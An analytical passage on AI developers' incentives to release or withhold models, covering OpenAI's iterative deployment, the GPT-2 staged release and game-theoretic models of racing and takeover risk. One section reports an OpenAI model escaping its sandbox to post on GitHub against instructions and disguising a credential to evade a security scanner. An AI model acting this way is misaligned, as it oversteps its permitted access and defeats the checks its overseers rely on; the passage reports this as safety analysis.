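Amodei calls the third argument a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to avoid looking worse. His main example, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, is Anthropic's safety framework, the responsible scaling policy. He says that it was the first such framework to be published and that other companies followed within months. He also says that Anthropic's decision to hold back a model before ChatGPT appeared had "real commercial consequences". This shows that the company was willing to accept commercial losses for the sake of caution, but also that the market didn't reward it for doing so.

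It is hard to know whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind were copying Anthropic. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that their safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but that large companies facing similar regulatory pressure might have developed them independently. Even if they were copying, that might not be enough to prevent a disaster. *Don't rely on a race to the top* distinguishes between pressuring developers to be safer and ensuring that none of them acts unsafely. If one careless developer could cause a disaster, improving the average developer doesn't help much.

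Developers also share some of the damage from each other's failures. In a prospectus passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry. This gives each developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But it also means that a developer may suffer for a rival's mistake despite its own care, and that careless developers benefit from the good reputation others have earned. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt safeguards similar to its own, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

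If investors valued caution highly, Anthropic would presumably emphasise in its prospectus how much it will spend on safety. The founders do write there that they started the company partly to help the world avoid AI's dangers, but Mowshowitz thinks the document mostly plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. This is one commentator's view, though he read the text closely.

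Safety can also be useful to a developer for reasons that have little to do with customers. American developers are calling for a slower pace while Chinese models undercut their prices. Kristy Loke, a governance researcher who spoke to Tom's Hardware, believes the American developers have both real safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute worries that regulators could let them form a "safety cartel". Rules that keep out cheaper competitors might benefit the leading developers without making their models safer.

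### Which failures the market corrects

Markets are good at correcting failures that happen often, hurt paying customers and are easy to trace to the developer. They do much less about harm to outsiders who can't sue, harm spread thinly across society, and rare disasters that do more damage than the company is worth.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found a similar division in what companies tell investors. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings that the companies involved made before and after each incident, using AI models to classify the incidents and filings and checking samples by hand. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for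 only 2 percent of harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the type of risk in the chatbot case in its filings, but not the type in the search case.

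Fraud falls in between, with companies never disclosing the relevant risk in 42 percent of incidents. Many of these involved outsiders misusing an AI system, for example to run fake advertisements on Facebook. The victims lose money, but the law largely protects the platform from their claims. Allmendinger and colleagues studied disclosures rather than costs, so some of the harms whose risks went undisclosed may have been expensive for the companies. Their data also exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not made such filings.

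The study also describes companies that did change their behaviour. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The researchers attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

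## The view that early release is the safer course

Some people accept that useful models reach the market sooner but don't think this is mainly bad. OpenAI, the best-known defender of this position, practises what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and using the experience to make the next one safer. On this view, a developer that kept its models to itself for years would get less practice and leave everyone else less prepared.

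### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI arrived at this policy after initially withholding GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text coherently. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it released only a much smaller version because it was worried about malicious uses. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists fake news, emails that impersonate someone and automated abuse on social media as examples. The small version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

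OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks with four outside research groups. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found text from the different versions. The scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version to 6.72 for the next version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the small size of that last increase as a reason to release the full model. The weakness of this reasoning is that a developer can justify every release by its small increase over the previous one, even when the increases add up to a large one.

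Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the text generated by the full model, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI found some talk of misuse on public forums but no strong evidence that anyone was carrying it out, though Solaiman and colleagues warn that governments and sophisticated criminals are harder to observe.

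OpenAI would probably have achieved little by withholding the full GPT-2 model for longer, because a developer can keep a capability from the public only while nobody else can supply it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2 by August 2019. Other organisations had released larger language models by November.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, explains the change more fully. The company used to expect AI to go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, and the only way to prepare for that was to treat weak models with more caution than they seemed to need, as it did with GPT-2. It now expects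 a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the best preparation for the next model is experience with the current one.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the second author of the 2019 study, accused the company of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). The study supports him, because Solaiman and colleagues already described staged release as a way to learn from smaller models before releasing larger ones, and to give the public time to become more sceptical of what it reads. That is very close to what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment. Brundage also argued that the 2025 post inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions while it looked for such evidence.

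### The case for small steps

OpenAI mainly argues that people need time to adapt. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (early 2023), the company says that a gradual transition lets people and governments understand the technology, adjust the economy and introduce regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. It wants to avoid a situation where humanity has "one shot to get it right". In *Our approach to AI safety*, it adds that people contribute more to decisions about AI when they have used it.

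Wide use also reveals faults that tests miss. If a fault appears once in every million tasks, a thousand employees who each give the model ten tasks a day would see it about once in 100 days. Ten million customers who each give it one task a day would see it about ten times a day. The developer would find the fault much sooner, but it would harm about ten customers a day until the developer fixed it.

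In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků notes that users got past ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite OpenAI's testing. He draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's. Because tests before release miss so much, he wants governments to decide which systems are too dangerous before anyone builds them.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, but Altman still defended learning from release. That November he called the break-ins part of a learning process and said that confronting reality was the only known way to make AI safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report.

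### Overhang

An overhang is ability that exists but is not yet in use. If a developer keeps improving its models without releasing them, an overhang builds up and the eventual release is a larger jump. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* put the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can perform at roughly seven months. At that rate, a developer that released a model every seven months would present the public with one doubling at a time, while a developer that waited 28 months would present a sixteenfold increase at once. Christiano's defence of his RLHF research rested partly on the same concern.

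The jump depends on continued development. A developer that stopped training more capable models while it worked on safety would not build up such an overhang, although its rivals might. The argument is therefore stronger against secret progress than against slower development.

OpenAI also uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what its tools can do and how typical people use them. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, applies the term to countries and warns that a few could pull far ahead of the rest. But developers have already released the abilities in this overhang, which suggests that people adapt more slowly than OpenAI's argument requires, and that releasing the next model sooner might only widen the gap. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, is sceptical of the idea itself. He notes that 80 percent of users use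 ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, and thinks it hasn't changed the lives of people who can't find a use for it on an average day.

### What release costs

A release brings in money and attention, which can speed up the next model. OpenAI acknowledged this in a 2023 essay, where it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. It promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and downsides shifted. It also argued that slower progress towards very powerful AI would be easier to make safe.

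These two aims can conflict. Suppose, in the example above, that income from regular releases shortened the doubling time by a fifth, from 7 months to 5.6. After 28 months, the best models would handle tasks 32 times as long as at the start, instead of 16 times. The public would see the change in small steps but would have to adapt to twice as much in the same period. The real effect is very uncertain, as Christiano's and Habryka's disagreement over ChatGPT showed. Early release is safer only if researchers and the public learn enough from it to make up for the time they lose.

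Some mistakes are also impossible to correct. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off, but once it publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy. Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first as an online service and then as weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's safeguards, for as little as $200 according to Janků. OpenAI accepts that developers should consider such modifications before they publish weights. Withholding a model isn't complete protection either, because thieves can steal it.

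Even if the developer can switch a model off, its first serious failure may do permanent damage. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks solid evidence about the danger of AI helping people make chemical or biological weapons may be impossible to get until systems that clearly pose this danger exist, "at which point the risks may be significant". He still recommends that companies publish imperfect safety frameworks early and revise them often, rather than wait for mature science. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which he discloses. His proposal applies OpenAI's method to safety policies, which are easier to correct than a model release because a company can't recall published weights.

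Experience with one model helps only if the developer has time to apply it before releasing the next. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research into a system's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. If that research takes six months and a developer releases a model every two months, two more models will be out before the results for the first arrive. OpenAI allowed for this problem with GPT-2, saying in August 2019 that misuse or a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the full model.

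OpenAI has since qualified its case. In its 2025 post, it said it might limit some models to trusted users, or release only tools that a model had developed. In *Our principles*, Altman called iterative deployment one safety strategy among several, and expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. Later in 2026 he said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Releasing models in small steps doesn't by itself set such a limit, because a series of small steps can lead to any level of capability.

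### Using a model without releasing it

A developer can use a model every day without releasing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a long-standing mathematical conjecture. But when it met a restriction, it kept trying, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

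In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on Slack, a messaging service. The challenge's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login credential to access other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and rejoined them later.

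OpenAI paused internal access because its existing tests hadn't caught this behaviour. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time. When OpenAI replayed earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

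OpenAI counts this as a success for iterative deployment, and it did apply the lessons before expanding access. But it learned them without selling the model to anyone. The episode is good evidence for trying models on real work in stages, but weaker evidence for general release. The lessons also took time to spread within the company. The Hugging Face break-in happened the same month. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every run in which its models used tools.

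Internal use can be worth more to a developer than sales. Suppose a developer has only enough chips either to serve customers, for a profit of $0.3 billion a month, or to run the model as a research assistant. If a month of that research raises its chance of winning a $50 billion market position by 2 percentage points, the expected gain is $1 billion, so the developer will keep the model to itself. A model that is more useful for research may therefore reach customers later, while the next model arrives sooner.

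Keeping a model internal also stops rivals from learning from it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method and used it, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same challenge.

In practice, a developer needs income to pay for its chips and can usually divide those chips between customers and research. OpenAI also attributes its pause to the model's faults, so the pause isn't an example of a company withholding a model for its research value. The incentive to withhold models for research will grow, though, as models do more of the work of building their successors.

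Apollo Research has raised concerns about developers' internal use of AI models, as have Kwon and Casper, partly because outsiders see so little of it. By August 2026 OpenAI was warning that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In September it added that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm through unauthorised actions during development as well as after release.

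Withholding a model while using it heavily can therefore have the disadvantages of both approaches. Development continues at full speed, or faster, while outsiders know only the older models on sale and unreleased capabilities build up inside the company. Developers could give the public some warning by disclosing what their internal models can do, but people would still have no experience of using them.

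## Does usefulness raise the reward for leading or the loss from disaster?

The inequality in the first section does not determine whether the value of leading grows faster than the loss from a disaster as AI systems become more useful. Three formal models of competition make this comparison exact, but none can show which actually grows faster.

All three models are games in the economist's sense. Each player chooses how fast or how carefully to work, and the outcome depends on everyone's choices. The researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. None of the models contains a number for usefulness. Usefulness can affect the outcome only through the payoffs, so the way to study it is to raise some payoffs, hold the others fixed and see how the equilibrium changes.

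### Cutting precautions to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random with all values between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

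A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, so when e is 0 it doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The researchers call e "enmity" because teams that hate each other suffer more from a rival's success. In a commercial race, e can also stand for the share of the value a team loses by coming second.

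In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose that all teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its own by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s in either case and the team gains e if it is the owner. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

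s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, the teams take every precaution. With three teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the equilibrium safety level is one third and the probability of disaster is 67 percent. The probability falls to 33 percent when µ is 2 and to zero when µ is 3. When µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting its precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors call c "capability", but they mean a team's skill at building AI, not what the AI can do for customers. Their result therefore doesn't show that more capable or more useful models make a race safer. Useful models could affect µ indirectly if the teams used them for research. If the best teams benefited most, the gaps between teams would widen and cutting corners would be less tempting, but if the models helped weaker teams catch up, the gaps would narrow and the danger would increase.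 The paper doesn't cover either possibility.

Usefulness has a more direct effect through e. Suppose that three teams compete with µ = 1, and that a working AI is worth $100 billion to the team that builds it and $60 billion to each of the others, who can still sell something similar. (These figures are invented.) Coming second forfeits 40 percent of the value, so e is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 17 percent. Now suppose the technology becomes more useful:

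- If both amounts double, e is still 0.4 and the risk stays at 17 percent.
- If only the winner's amount doubles, to $200 billion, e rises to 0.7 and the risk to 52 percent.
- If every team gains an extra $100 billion whoever wins, e falls to 0.2 and the teams take every precaution.

The winner receives $200 billion in all three cases. The risk depends on how much the other teams receive.

The value of second place also matters when the teams know each other's skill. The most skilled team then always wins, and its lead over the next team, Δ, determines how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to choose a level below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of less than s − Δ. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. A leader that is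 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3 if e is 1, but 0.6 if e is 0.5. A team that would do fairly well in second place has less reason to cut safety to overtake, so the leader can be more careful.

The race is more dangerous when teams know about skill levels than when they know nothing about them. With three teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the probability of disaster is 33 percent if no team knows any team's skill, 50 percent if each team knows only its own, and 53 percent if all the skills are public. A team that knows it is weak will try to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will take few precautions.

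The model is a simple race with a single finish line, in which teams know exactly how much risk they take on when they drop a precaution. Real developers release one AI system after another and often can't tell how much a month of testing would help. The model also has no separate value for the business a developer already owns, which is the usual reason for expecting a valuable company to be careful.

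### The prize, the stake and the hurdle

Gan does include such a value. The paper covers a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers chooses what share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to use to make its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. Using more compute for capability research shortens the period, but less than proportionally, because the supply of chips keeps growing. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that cuts its capability research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

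A disaster at any developer destroys the business of all of them. Gan measures the danger by adding up the hazard over time. For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 percent, which means about an 11 percent chance of disaster. Going more slowly gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but also means living longer with the dangerous models that already exist. In the main scenario the extra safety research matters more, so delay reduces the cumulative hazard. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the "value of a month", which is larger when developers are moving fast.

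If there is no disaster, every developer keeps a stake B and one of them also wins a prize Π. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, for example because customers can switch to a later model. The parameter κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-month lead raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A developer that is a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Developers discount later income at a rate r, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month.

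Now consider a developer that is level with its rivals and thinks about delaying by a month. It would receive everything a month later, which costs it a fraction r of its expected value. Its chance of winning the prize would also fall, by κ(N−1)/N². To turn this into a fraction of the developer's expected value, multiply it by the prize, Π, and divide by what the developer can expect to own if no disaster occurs, which is B + Π/N. The result is κ(N−1)π/N, where

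π = Π / (Π + N × B)

This π is the prize's share of everything the developers could own between them. (In the first section, π stood for a month's profit.)

The benefit of the delay is a lower risk of disaster. If all the developers delayed by a month, the hazard would fall by the full value of a month, but a single developer achieves only one Nth of this. It will therefore wait if

value of a month / N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

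Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's main result. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if

value of a month ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle. With three developers and a prize three times as large as each one's stake, π is one half. The hurdle is then 0.75 percent for Nr plus 7.5 percent for the prize, or about 8.3 percent a month. A common rule that delays everyone equally leaves each developer's chance of winning unchanged and gives the industry the full reduction in hazard, so the hurdle is r, or 0.25 percent a month, about 33 times lower.

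Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a stake of $1 trillion and the prize is worth $3 trillion, so that each can expect to own $2 trillion. A month's delay costs a developer $5 billion in discounting and another $50 billion by lowering its chance of winning by 1.67 percentage points. The total of $55 billion is 2.75 percent of $2 trillion, so the delay has to remove 2.75 percentage points of cumulative hazard to be worthwhile. A delay by all three developers would remove three times as much, which is why the hurdle is 8.25 percent.

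The same formula shows what happens if the technology becomes more useful while κ, r and the number of developers stay the same.

| What grows | Stake of each developer | Prize | Expected value of each developer | Cost of a month's delay | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $55 billion | 8.3% |
| Stake and prize both double | $2 trillion | $6 trillion | $4 trillion | $110 billion | 8.3% |
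| Only the prize doubles | $1 trillion | $6 trillion | $3 trillion | $107.5 billion | 10.8% |
| Only the stake doubles | $2 trillion | $3 trillion | $3 trillion | $57.5 billion | 5.8% |

Doubling both the stake and the prize doesn't change the hurdle, as in the first section's example. If only the prize doubles, a developer loses almost twice as much by waiting, but the hurdle rises by less than a third. A disaster would destroy the prize too, so a larger prize also gives the developer some reason to be careful. With these values of κ, r and N, the hurdle would be 0.75 percent without any prize and can't exceed 15.75 percent however large the prize becomes.

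### Why a high valuation doesn't settle the question

In Gan's model, knowing how much a leading developer is worth isn't enough to tell whether usefulness will make it careful, though people who expect that effect often point to that figure. Suppose a developer has a stake of $1 trillion and can expect a third of a $3 trillion prize, so its expected value is $2 trillion. That value would double if the stake alone grew to $3 trillion, or if the prize alone grew to $9 trillion. Investors would value the company the same either way, but the hurdle would be 4.5 percent in the first case and 12 percent in the second. The prize's share of expected value, π, would be a quarter in the first case and three quarters in the second. Gan calculated that the probability of catastrophe is about 49 percent at the lower share and 81 percent at the higher one, compared with 75 percent at the start.

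Being valuable makes a company more cautious only if it would keep most of that value without leading. This might be true of a developer whose customers have long contracts and would stay with a slightly worse model. It is less likely to be true of a developer whose share price depends on the hope that it will dominate the market in ten years.

Usefulness might also change κ. Halving κ lowers the hurdle to 4.5 percent, as does cutting π from a half to a quarter, because the formula multiplies the two. If customers can easily switch to whichever model is currently best, an early lead is worth little in the long run. A product that becomes more useful the longer a company uses it, perhaps by learning how the company works, could make an early lead last. Two models that are equally useful today could therefore create very different amounts of pressure.

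The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would put half of their compute into research, as the scenario required, rather than measuring it in a real market. This condition fixes only the product of κ and π. A prize share of a quarter with κ at 0.15 would fit it equally well, as would a share of three quarters with κ at 0.05. Doubling the prize would raise the hurdle to about 12.8 percent in the first case and 9.3 percent in the second. Developers' speed alone is therefore not enough to predict how strongly they would respond to a larger prize.

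The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario has three leading companies, a year and a half at full speed and a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which strict regulation might reduce to about 40 percent. The group is highly uncertain about these numbers and offers them only "for the sake of example". Gan also reports results for a takeover risk of 25 percent, where the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent and the prize accounts for a smaller part of it. Doubling the prize alone would raise the hurdle to about 2 percent, and doubling the stake alone would lower it to about 1.4 percent.

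With the original 75 percent, racing developers finish in 18 months, while a common rule would extend this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. Gan separates two causes of this gap. If the prize no longer depended on speed, but each developer still counted only its own share of the hazard, the probability would be 12 percent. If developers competed for the prize but counted all of the hazard their own research adds, it would be 33 percent. Each cause makes the other worse, because a developer has the most reason to hurry when it has a prize to win and ignores most of the harm it does.

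Gan leaves out the money developers earn from customers during the period, which is an important omission for a question about usefulness. If current AI models were more useful, customers would pay more for the same computing time, so developers would lose more revenue for each hour they used for research instead. That could slow research down, but the extra revenue from customers could also speed it up by paying for more chips. Gan's model can't show which effect is larger, because compute grows at the same rate whatever developers earn.

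Gan's results also depend on delay being worth more to developers who are moving fast. This fails if the period is very short, because hurrying then greatly reduces exposure to dangerous models. If the period is nine months, a developer whose rivals spend half of their compute on research would do better to slow down almost completely or go as fast as possible than to pick a speed in between. A higher hurdle then doesn't lead to slightly faster research, and small changes in the prize could have large effects or none.

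### When growth in profit outweighs the hazard

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace at the beginning and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment in response to each other. Each firm's speed lies between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest possible development, and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1, as researchers learn how to handle stronger systems. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below this threshold. If either firm goes above it, a disaster could happen that would end both firms' profits forever.

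Before a disaster, a firm's profit at each moment is

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where exp is the exponential function. A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress makes it shrink at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r. In the simplest version, the hazard has the same value λ at any distance above the threshold.

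Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of behaving. Racing means developing at full speed forever. Pacing means following the safety threshold at speed g without going above it. Suppose the firms start level with each other, exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both pace, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no hazard. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, at the price of a hazard λ. Both firms earn more by pacing if λ is larger than this first cutoff,

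(1 − g)(α − β)

If λ is smaller, each firm would abandon pacing, whatever it expected the other to do. A firm that races is sure to earn at least as much as it would if both raced, because its rival can't develop any faster than it does and can't increase the hazard.

For the second cutoff, suppose that one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down to the speed of the threshold, it loses growth at rate (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress harms it equally in both cases, so β doesn't affect the decision. The leader will slow down, even against a rival that never would, if λ is larger than

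(1 − g)α

The paper's main theorem uses these cutoffs to divide the possible situations into three groups. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a level start isn't. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above the higher cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but racing isn't. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. The paper shows that, as long as the hazard doesn't exceed the higher cutoff, threats to punish a rival for speeding up can't sustain permanent pacing below the lower cutoff.

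An example shows how usefulness could matter. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9, with g = 0.5, β = 1 and r = 3. If α is 2, the hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are possible. If α rises to 3 because each gain in capability adds more to profit, the cutoffs rise to 1 and 1.5. The hazard is then below both, so only racing is possible.

The values of the two outcomes explain the change. A profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today, and a constant hazard works like extra discounting. When α is 2, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. Both would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. When α is 3, the values are 0.50 and 0.53, so both firms do better if both race. They then have no reason to agree to slow down, even if they trust each other completely. Only outsiders, whose losses in a disaster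 don't appear in the firms' profits, would want such an agreement.

In Gan's main scenario, developers would gain from a common rule and lack only a way to enforce it. But if usefulness raises α far enough, none of them wants the limit, so bringing them together isn't enough. Someone who considers the harm to everyone else would have to impose it.

A firm's incentive to hurry depends on how much the next advance would add in proportion to what the firm already earns. If both firms earned ten times as much at every level of capability, this incentive would not change, because the next advance and the business they might lose would both be worth ten times as much. A firm that earns $10 billion a year and could earn another $1 billion from the next advance would gain 10 percent. If more useful existing models raised its income to $20 billion, the same advance would add only 5 percent. Very useful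 existing models can therefore weaken the incentive to hurry, but only if customers would keep buying them from a firm that didn't make the next advance.

In this model, stronger rivalry can help firms sustain pacing. Suppose α is 2, g is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.4. With β at 1, the lower cutoff is 0.5 and pacing can't last. If β rises to 1.5, so that each firm loses more from its rival's progress, the cutoff falls to 0.25 and pacing becomes possible. Racing together is then less attractive relative to slowing down together, because the firms cancel out more of each other's gains. In the models of Armstrong and Gan, a greater loss from falling behind always adds to the pressure. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that it can also give firms more reason to cooperate, if each can see what the other is doing and respond.

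Greater usefulness may also come with a different hazard. Suppose the new model that raises α to 3 is also more dangerous, and the hazard rises from 0.9 to 1.2. The hazard is now between the cutoffs of 1 and 1.5, so pacing is possible again. The added danger makes the firms more careful. A gain in reliability could instead favour racing, by making the model more profitable and a disaster seem less likely. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the true hazard, but real developers might race because good test results had misled them.

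Faster safety research can also make pacing possible again. With α at 3 and the hazard at 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the first cutoff to 0.8, and the firms then give up less growth by staying on the threshold. But racing remains an equilibrium too, so this doesn't guarantee that they will pace.

The firms' starting position can also rule out a slowdown. If they are already far above the threshold, they would have to pause for a long time before it caught up, and the hazard would continue during the pause. They then race forever, even under the strategy that leads to pacing from a level start. A developer that waits until its models are very profitable before considering pacing may therefore be too far above the threshold for a pause to be worthwhile.

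*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that cannot resume development after stopping. In this model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that always wrongly believes its rival is about to stop. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, or doubt that a rival would ever stop, they may continue until a disaster occurs.

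### What usefulness would have to change

In all three models, multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the outcome. A technology worth ten times as much is neither more dangerous nor more carefully developed for that reason alone. The outcome depends on how much a developer gains by moving ahead, compared with what it would keep anyway. Armstrong and his co-authors measure this with e, and Gan with π and κ. Fudenberg and Koh use α, which is slightly different because it isn't purely a reward for leading: when α is high, a firm gains from its own progress whether or not it overtakes its rival.

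The disagreement between the first two views is therefore partly about who receives the extra value. If customers want only the best model, or if a small lead in AI research grows into a large one, most of the gains from usefulness go to the leader and the pressure to hurry increases. If demand grows so much that several developers can sell all the computing time they have, a developer in third place may still have an excellent business, which it would lose in a disaster. Total spending on AI could be high in both situations, so it would be more informative to know how much revenue developers lose when a rival overtakes them, and how much of it they later win back.

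The number of developers also affects the comparison. In Gan's formula, the hurdle rises as developers are added. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, which can watch each other closely, so their results may be too hopeful for an industry where a developer has to trust several rivals at once.

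All three models are also more about development than release dates. Armstrong's race ends as soon as one team has built its AI. Gan's model has developers choose how much research to do and leaves out their income from selling current systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a new capability brings in profit and creates risk as soon as it exists, so firms never decide whether to sell a finished system. A real developer could slow its research and still release each system the day it is ready, or develop at full speed and keep the results to itself for months.

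The comparison between the reward for leading and the loss from disaster still applies to a finished AI system, but the amounts may be quite different. A developer can keep using the system internally while it delays release, so the benefits and dangers of that use continue. The theoretical models may therefore overestimate both what the developer gives up by releasing a month later and how much safer the delay makes everyone.

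## What a month's delay costs a developer

The formal models assume that a developer benefits from being ahead of its rivals. The size of the benefit depends on how quickly rivals catch up and whether customers then leave. Benchmark results and company accounts now give rough answers to both questions.

### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a capability index and tracks which model has the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models held the lead between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

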